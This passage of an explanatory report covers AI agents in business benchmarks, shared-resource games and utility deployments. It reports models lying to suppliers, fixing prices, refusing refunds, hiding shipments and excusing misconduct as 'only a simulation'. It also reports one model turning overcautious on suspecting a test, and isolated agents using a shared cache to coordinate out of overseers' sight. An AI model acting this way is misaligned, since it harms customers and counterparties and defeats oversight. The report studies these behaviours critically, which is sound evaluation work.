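| GPT | GPT-5.5: $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619; GPT-6 Sol: $14,428; GPT-6 Astra: $15,515 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.6: $8,018; Opus 4.7: $10,937; Opus 5: $11,182; Opus 5.5: $9,235 |
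| Grok | Grok 4.3: $35; Grok 4.5: $3,887; Grok 4.6: $9,047; Grok 4.7: $10,537 |

Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores and finds an increase of $822 a month. The line leaves out new models that do worse than old ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which earned less than Opus 5, although Opus 5's score has a margin of about $2,100 either way on the leaderboard. At $822 a month, the record would take nearly five more years to reach the estimated $63,000 for a good human strategy, but there is no particular reason to expect growth to stay linear. The $63,000 is calculated from earnings of $206 a day for 302 days, and people might find it hard to achieve.

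Progress on CEO-Bench has been much faster. The best run of Claude Opus 4.7 ended with about $71,000, compared with $2.4 million for Opus 4.8 and $12.6 million for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 ended with $33,000 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million. These models predate GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, so the mid-2026 results probably understate what the best agents can do now. Results from EnterpriseArena and YC-Bench are even more likely to understate it, because they tested models from early 2026 or before.

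Newer models can also recognise the benchmark. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, relays a November post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th in Vending-Bench 2. The model recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price. When a supplier went out of business, the model suspected a trap. It also negotiated weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicion may have made it overcautious, but we can't tell from the ranking alone. The suspicion also makes the score harder to interpret, because a model that thinks its suppliers are fake may treat real ones differently.

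Part of a high score can come from dishonesty. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. Chen and colleagues object that the suppliers in Vending-Bench, which are also language models, can reward promises that no real business would believe. The agents are told that only their bank balance counts, so the lies are a specification failure as well as misconduct.

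### How much a solver would help

The agents in OutfitterBench had no solver, and the lantern and the chairs look like errors that even a simple scheduling program would catch. The rental shop's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much a solver might help, though none of these tests runs the same agent with and without one in the same business. The fixed rule, which checks its calendar before every booking, paid 263 yuan in compensation on average, while GLM 5.2 paid 1,578 and DeepSeek 1,324. If GLM had paid only as much as the rule, it would have gained about 1,084 yuan instead of losing 231, and DeepSeek would have gained 487 instead of losing 573.

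For the four models with the least reliable schedules, this change would close 30–47% of the gap to GPT 6.1 Sol. For Claude Opus 5.5 it would close only 11%, because most of its weakness had other causes. The estimate is crude because it ignores the other bookings that an agent might have taken, and because the rule had fewer bookings to get wrong. A full solver could also choose a more profitable set of bookings, but it would need good estimates of what customers are willing to pay. An agent that cuts its prices after every rejection would give it poor ones.

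A solver also can't correct a false rule, just as it can't detect a line limit missing from an agent's power-grid code. If DeepSeek had written a scheduling program on day 178, it might well have coded in its new false rule that chairs can go out again on the day they return. A calendar that the shop's owner builds into the booking software would be safer than one the agent can rewrite.

CEO-Bench shows that access to code is not enough by itself. Its agents could write and run Python programs and search the company's databases. Late in its best run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program that tracked when each group of customers would pay and calculated its final cash under several assumptions about how many customers would leave. It still finished 20% below the fixed rule. The comparison is only weak evidence about solvers, since an agent must work out what customers want before it can write down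 a problem for a solver.

The stock-ordering tests by Baek and colleagues are closer to a direct comparison, because the goal and the costs were known. Giving the newer model the formula's recommendation raised its score by about 9%, and letting people place each order after seeing the model's advice helped by a similar amount. Duan, Hu and Jiang found a larger benefit for GPT-4o when conventional algorithms did all the calculation. A formula or solver therefore seems most useful when the problem is well defined and the model is weak at arithmetic, though newer models may be able to supply some of the needed algorithms on their own.

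### Shops in the real world

Real customers can do things that a simulation's designers didn't anticipate. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. The second phase used newer models, better tools for tracking stock and costs, and another agent acting as chief executive, and most of the losses stopped. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures that made Claude check prices and delivery times before making an offer. This fits the results from the rental shop, where a fixed rule beat most of the models just by checking each booking against a calendar.

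The chief executive was less of a safeguard in another trial. Futurism reports that two agents, one acting as chief executive, ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices with $1,000 to start. They ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business ended in financial ruin. OutfitterBench could not have revealed this weakness to persuasion, because its customers follow fixed rules and can't talk the manager into buying things. But Project Vend and the kiosk both used models that are now old, so neither shows how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would do in the same offices.

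Andon Labs has since deployed agents called Luna and Mona in physical retail. The news tracker Distill Intelligence reports that Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and accepted a loss on one event to gain publicity. Sales figures without costs don't show whether a shop makes money, and Mona's choice to lose money for publicity makes its performance hard to judge over a short period.

Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has agents invent and run their own businesses in the real world. By December 5, 2026, eight of the businesses listed had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. The worst was a service for printing funeral programmes, with two sales and a loss of $503. New businesses often spend money before they earn any, and these had no human-run equivalents for comparison, so the losses don't yet show that the agents chose or managed their businesses badly.

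## Several AI agents sharing a market or a resource

When AI agents share a resource or a market, each agent's result depends on what the others do and on which agreements they make, keep or break. For example, five agents can each run a fishing boat well and still empty the lake. Coordination is therefore a separate ability, and a high score in running a business alone is weak evidence of it. Coordination can also harm outsiders, as when rival shops agree to overcharge their customers.

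### The shared fishery

Suppose five boats share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month the boats catch what they like, and the remaining fish then double, up to the ceiling of 100 tons. If the lake holds h tons and the boats catch x in total, next month's stock is

min(100, 2 × (h − x)).

The stock doesn't shrink as long as 2 × (h − x) ≥ h, which means x ≤ h/2. Starting from a full lake, the boats can catch 50 tons a month (10 tons each) indefinitely, or 600 tons a year. If each boat tries to catch 12 tons instead, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, and the boats take the last fish in the third month. Their total for the year is 160 tons.

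Each boat still has a reason to take more than its share. If one boat catches 20 tons while the others catch 10, next month's stock is 80 tons instead of 100. To bring the stock back to 100, the boats must then catch 30 tons instead of 50. If they share this cut equally, each gives up 4 tons, so the boat that took 10 extra is 6 tons ahead and each of the other four is 4 tons behind. A single owner of all five boats would have no reason to take the extra 10 tons, because doing so would lose 10 tons overall.

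In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) simulated this problem in an environment called GovSim. Five copies of the same language model fished a shared lake. Each month they chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had taken, and then talked. If the fish stock fell below 5 tons, it collapsed permanently. Two other versions used the same arithmetic for a shared pasture and a polluted river. Each model had 15 runs of up to 12 months.

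GPT-4o sustained the resource for the full year in eight runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven, GPT-4 Turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. The other eight models in the main results never did, and most of them exhausted the resource in about a month. Their agents ended with about 20 tons each, but could have had 120 with restraint.

Much of this failure came from a lack of competence. Even a selfish agent loses if the lake is emptied early, and models that were better at calculating the sustainable catch kept the resource alive longer. When models chose a catch outside the group, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Talking to each other partly made up for this weakness. When Piatti and colleagues prevented the four best models from communicating, overuse rose by 22%. In most of the conversations they analysed, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable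 catch.

Survival also increased by four months on average when each agent received a one-sentence hint that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues see this as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody did that?" kind. But the hint included the sustainable limit, so the agents didn't have to calculate it.

The agreements were fragile. Three months into the runs, the researchers added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit to groups of four GPT-4o agents. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell by almost half. In one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

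### Newer models and unequal power

Later versions of the fishery change the rules as well as the models, so they don't show clearly how much models have improved. *Theory of Scene*, for instance, removes the conversations. In another variant, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), groups of GPT-5.4 Mini lasted 10.2 rounds on average in one condition and 7.0 in another, where no agent survived.

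Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested a similar game with four agents and a stock worth $120. In some versions, one agent moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "boss" had the same limit as the others, while a "king" could take everything that was left. The table gives the share of five runs in which the stock lasted all 12 rounds:

| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king | With a king who can misreport the stock |
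|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The high scores among equal agents are weak evidence of progress, because GPT-4o also scored 100% in Borah's game, despite scoring only 53% in GovSim. Agents give up much less by showing restraint in Borah's game than in GovSim. Each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves behind. Taking $3 therefore earns it $1 but reduces its share of the remainder by $0.75, for an immediate gain of only $0.25.

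GPT-5 kept the stock alive in every run among equals, but with a king the stock lasted 3.8 rounds on average. The king can't have gained much from this, because all four agents together earned $185 on average, less than the $231 that each one earned among equals. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and GPT-6.2 may behave differently. But the result shows that a group that succeeds as equals may fail when power is distributed differently.

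### Price-fixing in the vending-machine arena

An agreement to limit catches in a fishery protects the stock for everyone who uses it, but when sellers in a market agree not to cut prices, their customers pay more. Andon Labs tests the market case in Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of its vending-machine simulation. Several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and send money.

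Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) described five runs in which Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 competed. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Yet it finished last of the three. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels (groups of sellers that fix prices) in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

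Andon Labs called Fable 5 a partial step back from Opus 4.8. Its May post, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), had reported that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and showed no deceptive or power-seeking conduct. Opus 4.8 also earned less. Novak (2026), in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, reports as one explanation for both changes that Anthropic had removed training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, which Andon Labs believed had contributed to the earlier models' dishonesty.

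In the July runs, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. The models knew that their rivals were AI, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, retells TechCrunch's account of one price agreement. All three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but chose not to report it. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the simulation's management and demanded that it punish or disqualify Opus.

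Such agreements tend to collapse because a seller can earn more by slightly undercutting the others. At $2.15, each bottle earns 65 cents, so three machines that share 300 sales equally earn $65 each. If one machine charges $2.14 and all the customers go to it, it earns $192. Breaking the deal was dishonest towards the other sellers, but customers paid a cent less than the cartel had planned. Counts of broken deals are therefore a poor measure of harm to customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT two and Kimi one.

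TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six arena runs. Sol refunded $655 and still finished ahead. Opus 5 once calculated that leaving refund requests unanswered would save money and carry no clear penalty. The Japanese aggregator TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. TechRepublic wrongly attributes Opus 5's record average of $11,182 to this competition, but that figure comes from the tests in which the model ran its machine alone.

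Andon Labs found that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. By September, its successor, Opus 5.5, had considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. In four games against each other, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094, and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930. None of the three colluded, but they cheated in other ways. Opus 5.5 still refused refunds, GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had failed to charge for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

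Shortages may encourage dishonesty too, though the evidence is weak. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that agents with low stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned message, such as one that deceives another agent. When other language models judged the messages, the figure fell to between 1.3 and 1.4, and the link with low stock could be due to chance.

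### What the agents were told to do

Each model's task in the arena was to make more money than the others, according to TechRepublic. The models could write to management, but every message received the same automatic reply, saying that management might or might not act. Management never intervened. TechRepublic mentions no rule against fixing prices or ignoring refunds.

Like the lies to suppliers in the solo tests, this conduct was partly a specification failure, but ignorance of the law doesn't explain it. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, and later proposed price floors anyway. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered presenting it as "market stabilization". Fable 5 did, however, refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

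A clear prohibition might prevent much of this behaviour. TechRepublic cites a different test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model. Repeating the arena games with and without a ban on collusion would show whether a ban also reduces cartels. Having management respond to some complaints would also help, since the July runs combined a poor goal with no working oversight.

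### Whether the agents were only playing a game

A model that thinks it is in a simulation may reason like a Monopoly player, who can bankrupt friends without being a ruthless person. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) raises a related objection to experiments on cooperation. Researchers often tell models that they are in a "public goods game", which the models probably recognise from their training data, and the experimenter sets the payoffs. Such tests can show that models can maintain norms, but not what they would prioritise in a job that has no score.

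Some agents clearly recognised that they were in a test. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". This is direct evidence for the objection, and Andon Labs says that Fable 5's excuses often stemmed from its awareness of the simulation. Fable 5 might well behave better in a real shop.

Awareness of the simulation doesn't fully explain the collusion. Fable 5 also said that price-fixing was wrong even in a simulation, and it refused to commit insurance fraud, though that would have hurt nobody either. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 refused to collude under similar incentives. They may have been less aware of the simulation, or more suspicious that someone was testing their honesty, so their refusals don't prove that they would behave well in a real market. The differences between the models suggest that training matters and that a competitive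 simulation doesn't force models to collude.

The results also matter in practice, because an agent that behaves well only when it believes its customers are real could cheat real people if it mistakes them for simulated ones. Both arrive as text, so the agent may not be able to tell them apart. To find out how often agents make this mistake, researchers would need to vary how realistic the simulation looks, ask the models whether the customers are real, and compare the models' behavior.

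### Agents that form their own rules

Coordination can also develop as a side effect of other work. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five agents had separate programming tasks but shared one computer for running and testing their code. Each agent usually had 25 minutes per task and 1,000 credits. Before each turn on the computer, the agents declared how much time they wanted and how much they would bid. They could also exchange private messages, and then they voted on the order. The researchers told them to rely mainly on the bids.

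The newer and larger models added rules of their own. Some pairs agreed to take turns, others repaid earlier favours, and one group used the order of task numbers to break ties. Agents sometimes gave up a better position to keep a promise. Claude Opus 5 showed concern for its reputation in 30% of rounds, and GLM-5.3 formed coalitions in 27%. Smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did neither and mostly relied on familiar rules, such as letting the shortest job go first. GLM-5.3 agents did no favours and formed no coalitions when they had no memory of earlier rounds.

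Whether these rules are good depends on whom they serve. Letting an agent with an urgent deadline go first can help the group. But two bidders who take turns instead of competing are doing what companies do when they rig an auction by rotating the winning bid. In 2–6% of rounds, agents based on three of the models favoured a coalition partner over an outsider with a similar claim. An agent that honours a private deal may also give away computer time that its user needs, without the user knowing.

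The percentages are approximate because language models classified the behaviour. Some agents also treated the task as a test, and one wrote that graders were probably checking how it handled its deadline. But similar behaviour has appeared outside such experiments. Kumar and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI, documented by the research organisation METR, in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared software cache as a message board. They invented labels such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, and pressed one another to keep commitments.

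### A central planner or negotiation

A central planner could easily manage the GovSim fishery if the boats followed its quotas. It would set the total catch at half the stock and give each of the five boats an equal share, which would yield 600 tons over a year. Groups of GPT-4o agents averaged 330 tons, or 55% of that. The agents had the information the planner would need, including the size of the stock and how fast it grew, so the gap measures what they lost through poor calculation and poor coordination.

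This comparison is with a calculated ideal, though, and real planners face harder problems. Suppose three agents need a shared computer for 2, 5 and 8 minutes. If the jobs run from shortest to longest, the agents wait 3 minutes on average; in the reverse order, they wait 7. A central scheduler that knows the true times can find the better order instantly. But if shorter jobs go first, each agent has a reason to understate its time, so the scheduler must check the claims or penalise false ones. Negotiation doesn't solve this problem, since agents can also lie to one another.

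Kumar and colleagues did not run the same tasks with a scheduler that set the order itself, and did not establish whether the agents' rules improved or worsened the results overall. A fair experiment would give both arrangements the same agents, tasks and information, then compare missed deadlines, finished work and how evenly the agents shared the computer. It would also count the time and money the agents spent negotiating. In SCARCE, time spent negotiating did not count towards the deadlines, partly because some agents avoided negotiating when it did.

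Borah's king also differs from a central planner. It could take what it wanted but couldn't set anyone else's catch, and nothing required it to serve the group. Centralising a decision helps only if the planner pursues the group's interests, or if someone can stop it when it doesn't. A central scheduler also doesn't prevent private deals. SCARCE used one to allocate turns, but the order depended on the agents' votes, and the agents could agree among themselves how to vote.

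## AI in daily use in electricity, data centres and logistics

AI systems in daily use deal with real weather, real customers and faulty data, but nobody can rerun the same day without them to see what difference they made. Most of the published evidence comes from the companies that use or sell these systems, and how useful a figure is depends on what the company compared it with.

An April 2026 Deloitte survey of executives from 60 investor-owned US utilities found that the utilities' most mature uses of AI were inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, detecting faults early and managing outages (*Deloitte*, T&D World). They had made less progress with AI in planning and system design.

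### Reviewing outage requests in California

CAISO, California's grid operator, uses language-model agents to help check requests to take power plants and lines out of service, usually for maintenance. It does this for its own grid and for much of the western US, where it oversees reliability. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO officials Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare the work to airport security because staff must verify every request and a single error can have serious consequences. For example, if a request names the wrong line, the next day's plan may send power over a line that will be out of service.

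Over 500 new outage requests for power plants and 200 for transmission equipment arrive each day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night, the system analyses over 500 outage requests for the next day in under eight minutes. It checks how the grid model represents each outage and how the outage would affect the market, compares it with past outages and searches for important keywords. Reviewers start their day with a report that flags anomalies, and they make the final decision. Other agents answer questions about procedures, with citations, and watch critical outages for new problems. The figures on workload and speed come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, in which Khuhro summarises a 2026 conference talk by Gopinathan. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO.

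The eight minutes are computer time, and people start their reviews afterwards, so the whole job still takes longer than eight minutes. If the 40 hours cover 700 requests, each takes about 3.4 minutes. If the nightly report saved one minute per request, analysts would save about 12 hours a day, but they would save nothing if checking the report's flags also took a minute per request.

CAISO planned to measure the saving. In 2025, Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that the first metric would be the total time operators spend on reviews, and that CAISO was still working out how long reviews took without the system. The 40 hours may be that baseline, but Khuhro gives no comparable figure for reviews with the system.

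CAISO (also called California ISO) has itself published less about results. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, writing during the pilot, said only that they expected faster checks if the prototype met its targets. CAISO still called the project a pilot in its review of 2025. Khuhro says the system is now in production.

Faster reviews are an improvement only if reviewers still catch as many errors. CAISO could test this with old requests whose errors it already knows. Half of the reviewers would get the AI's report, and CAISO would compare how long each group took and how many errors it found.

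### Savings from dispatch and weather forecasts

The head of analytics at NextEra Energy, which owns the utility Florida Power and Light, said on September 2, 2026, that using AI to improve outage scheduling and dispatch (deciding how much each running plant should produce) had saved customers "over $20 million" so far that year, according to Power Magazine's *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*. The company's tool, Grid Composer, combines live measurements, demand and plant data, and compares the dispatchers' manual decisions with an optimised alternative.

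Manual dispatch is a reasonable baseline, but the size of the saving depends on what information was available to the tool and to the dispatchers. In the earlier example of a utility that commits power a day ahead, the best possible commitment, 112 MW, still costs an average of $480 an hour more than a plan made with perfect knowledge of demand. A tool that planned past days using actual demand would therefore appear to save an average of $480 an hour, even if the utility had made the best possible commitment each day. Power Magazine doesn't say how NextEra calculated its figure.

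Comparing this year's costs with last year's would not solve the problem, because cheaper gas or a mild winter could lower fuel costs whether or not the tool worked. It would be better to store both plans before each day begins, then calculate what each would have cost given the demand and breakdowns that followed. Randomly choosing which method to use each week would be better still, because the utility would then carry out both kinds of plan.

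Even a well-measured saving might not be due to AI. NextEra also combined data on fuel, maintenance, trading and power plants that separate teams used to manage. A conventional optimisation solver with the same data might have saved as much. NextEra has a commercial interest in the result too, because it now sells versions of its tools to other utilities through Google Cloud. It announced the savings at an event hosted by Google Cloud.

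Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, is working with Google on a custom version of the AI weather model WeatherNext 2 to forecast demand better. The savings are still only expected. The utility's chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, said that a more accurate forecast "could save millions of dollars a year" (Google Cloud, 2026). According to Wilson, an error of one degree can change the power needed by about 100 MW and, on the coldest day, cost up to $100,000 an hour. This implies a price of about $1,000 for each missing MWh.

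At that price, Santee Cooper would have to avoid ten such hours to save $1 million. Much of the benefit could therefore come from a few hours in a cold winter, and a mediocre model might save more in a harsh year than an excellent one would in a mild year. Measuring a model's value would take several winters and a comparison with what the utility would have bought on the same days using its existing forecasts.

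The model may also help least with the decisions that most affect these costs. Google's Raiford Smith said at the press conference that physics-based forecasts do "a pretty good job" for the first 24 to 48 hours and get much worse after that, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. A utility makes many of its purchases within those first two days. In tests against past weather, WeatherNext 2 beat a physics-based model at three days, but its advantage was less clear after a simple correction improved the physics-based forecasts.

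Wilson said that people would remain accountable and continue to manage risk. Santee Cooper did not immediately answer questions about what the tools cost or exactly which processes it would automate, so the net saving cannot be estimated.

### Data centres that cut their own demand

Grid planners usually assume that a large data centre will draw full power even when the grid is under the most strain in winter. New centres may therefore have to wait years for more lines and substations. If a centre could reliably reduce its demand on request, it might connect sooner.

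Emerald AI makes software called Conductor that reduces a data centre's power use when a grid operator requests it. The request states how much to cut, when to start, how fast and for how long. Conductor predicts how much power each computing job will use, then limits the power of some chips and pauses less important jobs until total power use reaches the target. It improves its predictions by learning how each type of job responds. People decide beforehand which jobs have priority, but they do not approve the individual steps.

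In December 2025, Emerald AI and its partners tested Conductor for five days on 96 graphics chips in a London data centre. The cluster used 130 kW. The main results appear in Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius' *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026) and in a technical paper by Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Immediate cut, modelled on a 2019 loss of two British power plants | 30% less power within 40 seconds |
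| Immediate 40% cut | Reached in about a minute |
| Cuts of 10–40% lasting 2–10 hours | Held throughout; in the long test, top-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their performance |

The two detailed accounts of the trial describe 22 simulated grid events, which together contained over 200 power targets. The cluster met all of them. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* mistakenly reports more than 200 events, and a review, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), repeats the figure. Targets within one event share the same jobs and conditions, so the trial is closer to 22 independent tests than to 200. A perfect record on 22 independent tests would suggest, with 95% confidence, a true failure rate below about 13%, compared with about 1.5% for 200 tests.

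Conductor clearly caused the cuts, because power fell within a minute of signals that came without warning and at times Emerald AI did not choose. The data centre's own meters also helped check the software's measurements. This makes the trial more convincing than a company's estimate of its annual savings, even though 13 of the paper's 18 authors work for Emerald AI, in which National Grid and the chip maker NVIDIA have both invested.

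The cost of the cuts is less certain. Emerald AI and the data centre's owner, Nebius, chose the jobs, mostly training runs. A program started them at random, and no paying customer was waiting for the results. The 98.8% figure covers only the top-priority jobs, and most of the delay fell on less important ones. A commercial centre would need to know how much money customers would want in return for accepting such delays.

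The cluster was also tiny compared with the problems it was meant to help solve. One test replayed a surge in demand of nearly 1 gigawatt, which occurred when millions of British viewers switched on kettles and other appliances after a football match. Cutting a 130-kilowatt cluster's demand by 40% frees 52 kilowatts, so offsetting the surge would take about 19,000 such clusters. National Grid estimates that the more than 6 gigawatts of data centres planned by 2030 could free up more than 2 gigawatts when needed. They would have to cut their demand by about a third, which may be hard for centres that mainly answer users' questions in real time.

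Moving work elsewhere could help those centres. Williams and colleagues report shifting 10% of a language model's live traffic from Virginia to Illinois when a Virginia utility faced a winter peak. An earlier Emerald AI trial in Phoenix cut the power use of 256 chips by 25% for three hours. According to *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025), the trial ran 212 jobs in 33 experiments, all of which met their power and performance targets. The partners plan to use the same approach next at Aurora, a Virginia centre of nearly 100 MW, over 700 times the size of the London cluster.

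### Google's scheduling rule

Google has also used AI to write a short rule for managing its data centres. Conventional software applies the rule, so a model doesn't have to make each decision. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that wrote it. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

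One of the problems was how to assign computing jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processor cores are still free, which strands those cores. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job needs, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives each machine a penalty of

c + m + c/m + m/c,

and prefers the machine with the lowest penalty. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job uses up both resources at the same rate.

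Suppose a job needs 8 cores and 32 GB of memory. Machine A has 16 free cores and 64 GB, so c and m are both 0.5 and the penalty is 3. Machine B has 32 free cores but only 40 GB, so c is 0.25, m is 0.8 and the penalty is about 4.6. The job goes to A because its penalty is lower. On B, the job would have left 24 cores free but only 8 GB of memory, too little for many other jobs to use those cores.

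Google first tested the rule in a simulator, using past workloads and then newer ones that AlphaEvolve had not used. The new rule performed better than the existing one, so Google applied it across all its data centres. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulations. The simulator tested both rules on the same workloads, a comparison that NextEra's figure lacks. The measurements after the rollout are weaker evidence, because the workload and the machines also change over time.

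Engineers could read the whole rule before they approved it, which was one reason Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The rule only ranks machines that the existing software has already found can run the job, so a poor ranking wastes capacity but doesn't produce an infeasible plan. People approve the rule because decisions are made too quickly for them to approve each one.

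### Warehouses

Amazon's warehouses are among the largest deployments of AI in logistics. When the company announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, it said that DeepFleet, a new model that coordinates the robots' movements, would improve their travel time by 10%. This was a forecast, and shorter trips don't necessarily mean faster deliveries, because if packing is the slowest step, robots that arrive sooner will wait longer.

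An older study at the Chinese company Alibaba provides better evidence because it had a comparison group. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined software that selects a box for workers to use for each order. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had information that the software lacked, such as that an item was bulkier than its recorded size. In other cases, the recommended packing was too complicated to be worth the effort.

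The researchers used machine learning to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the new software or the old. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Random assignment rules out explanations such as a quieter month or more experienced workers. These gains apply only to the targeted packages, so the effect on the whole warehouse was smaller.

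The study also shows that a plan's real cost can differ from its calculated cost when workers don't follow the plan. The old software often recommended the boxes calculated to be most efficient, but this helped little when workers chose different ones.

### Missed events and stale data

Reviewers can spot a false alarm more easily than an error the system failed to flag. Suppose 7 of California's 700 daily requests contain a serious error, and the system flags 6 of them along with 34 harmless requests. Reviewers who check only the 40 flagged requests will finish quickly but miss the seventh error. If they also check a random tenth of the other 660 requests, they will find one missed error every ten days on average. That is enough to estimate how often the system misses errors, but most of the errors it misses will still get through.

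Utilities raised this problem at the conference panel that Khuhro describes. The panel recommended comparing AI with conventional methods, testing each use and each region separately, and keeping people as a second line of defence. The last measure works only if people still check some of what the AI did not flag.

Stale data can mislead both the AI and the people checking it. If a line returns to service at 5 pm but the database updates at midnight, an agent asked at 6 pm will say the line is still out and cite a genuine record to support it. CAISO's system bases its answers on retrieved documents, which reduces the risk that it will invent facts but doesn't make the documents current. Alex Anderson of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned the panel that stale data could lead to invalid answers and possibly to cascading failures. Anderson also said that language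 models sometimes invent types of grid data or ignore instructions about which query language to use.

Utilities may have to repair their records before they can rely on AI to read them, as EPRI Journal argues in *Why Data Readiness is One of Utilities' Most Urgent AI Challenges* (2026). Old software is another obstacle. Ruth Scotti, who used to lead innovation at the utility Consumers Energy, says in Latitude Media's *The state of utility AI adoption* that a tool with much richer data could overwhelm a utility's existing systems.

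### Audit trails and the New York inquiry

After a mistake, investigators need to know what the AI did. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, but the problem it describes is serious. If an agent recommended approving an outage that then overloaded a line, the overload alone would not show whether the agent had misread the request, correctly followed an outdated procedure, or given a warning that the reviewer ignored.

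To tell them apart, a utility would have to store the data and documents as they were when the agent read them, the model version, each tool the agent used, its recommendation and what the reviewer did next. A citation shows which document the system gave as support, but not whether that document was current or which others the system ignored. A model's explanation of its reasoning is also not a reliable record of what caused its answer.

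On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI within 60 days, and to disclose their AI policies and procedures. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission will compare these policies with accepted standards for managing AI. The commission's concerns include invented answers, bias, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", meaning that a system may fail when conditions change.

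The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says that utilities must report twice a year and state which type of AI they use. Stating the type should make the reports easier to interpret, because the order defines AI broadly enough that it may cover conventional optimisation solvers as well as language models. The reports can show that a utility uses AI to predict outages, for example, but regulators would also need records of past predictions to find out how often those predictions are wrong.

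### Why control rooms keep human approval

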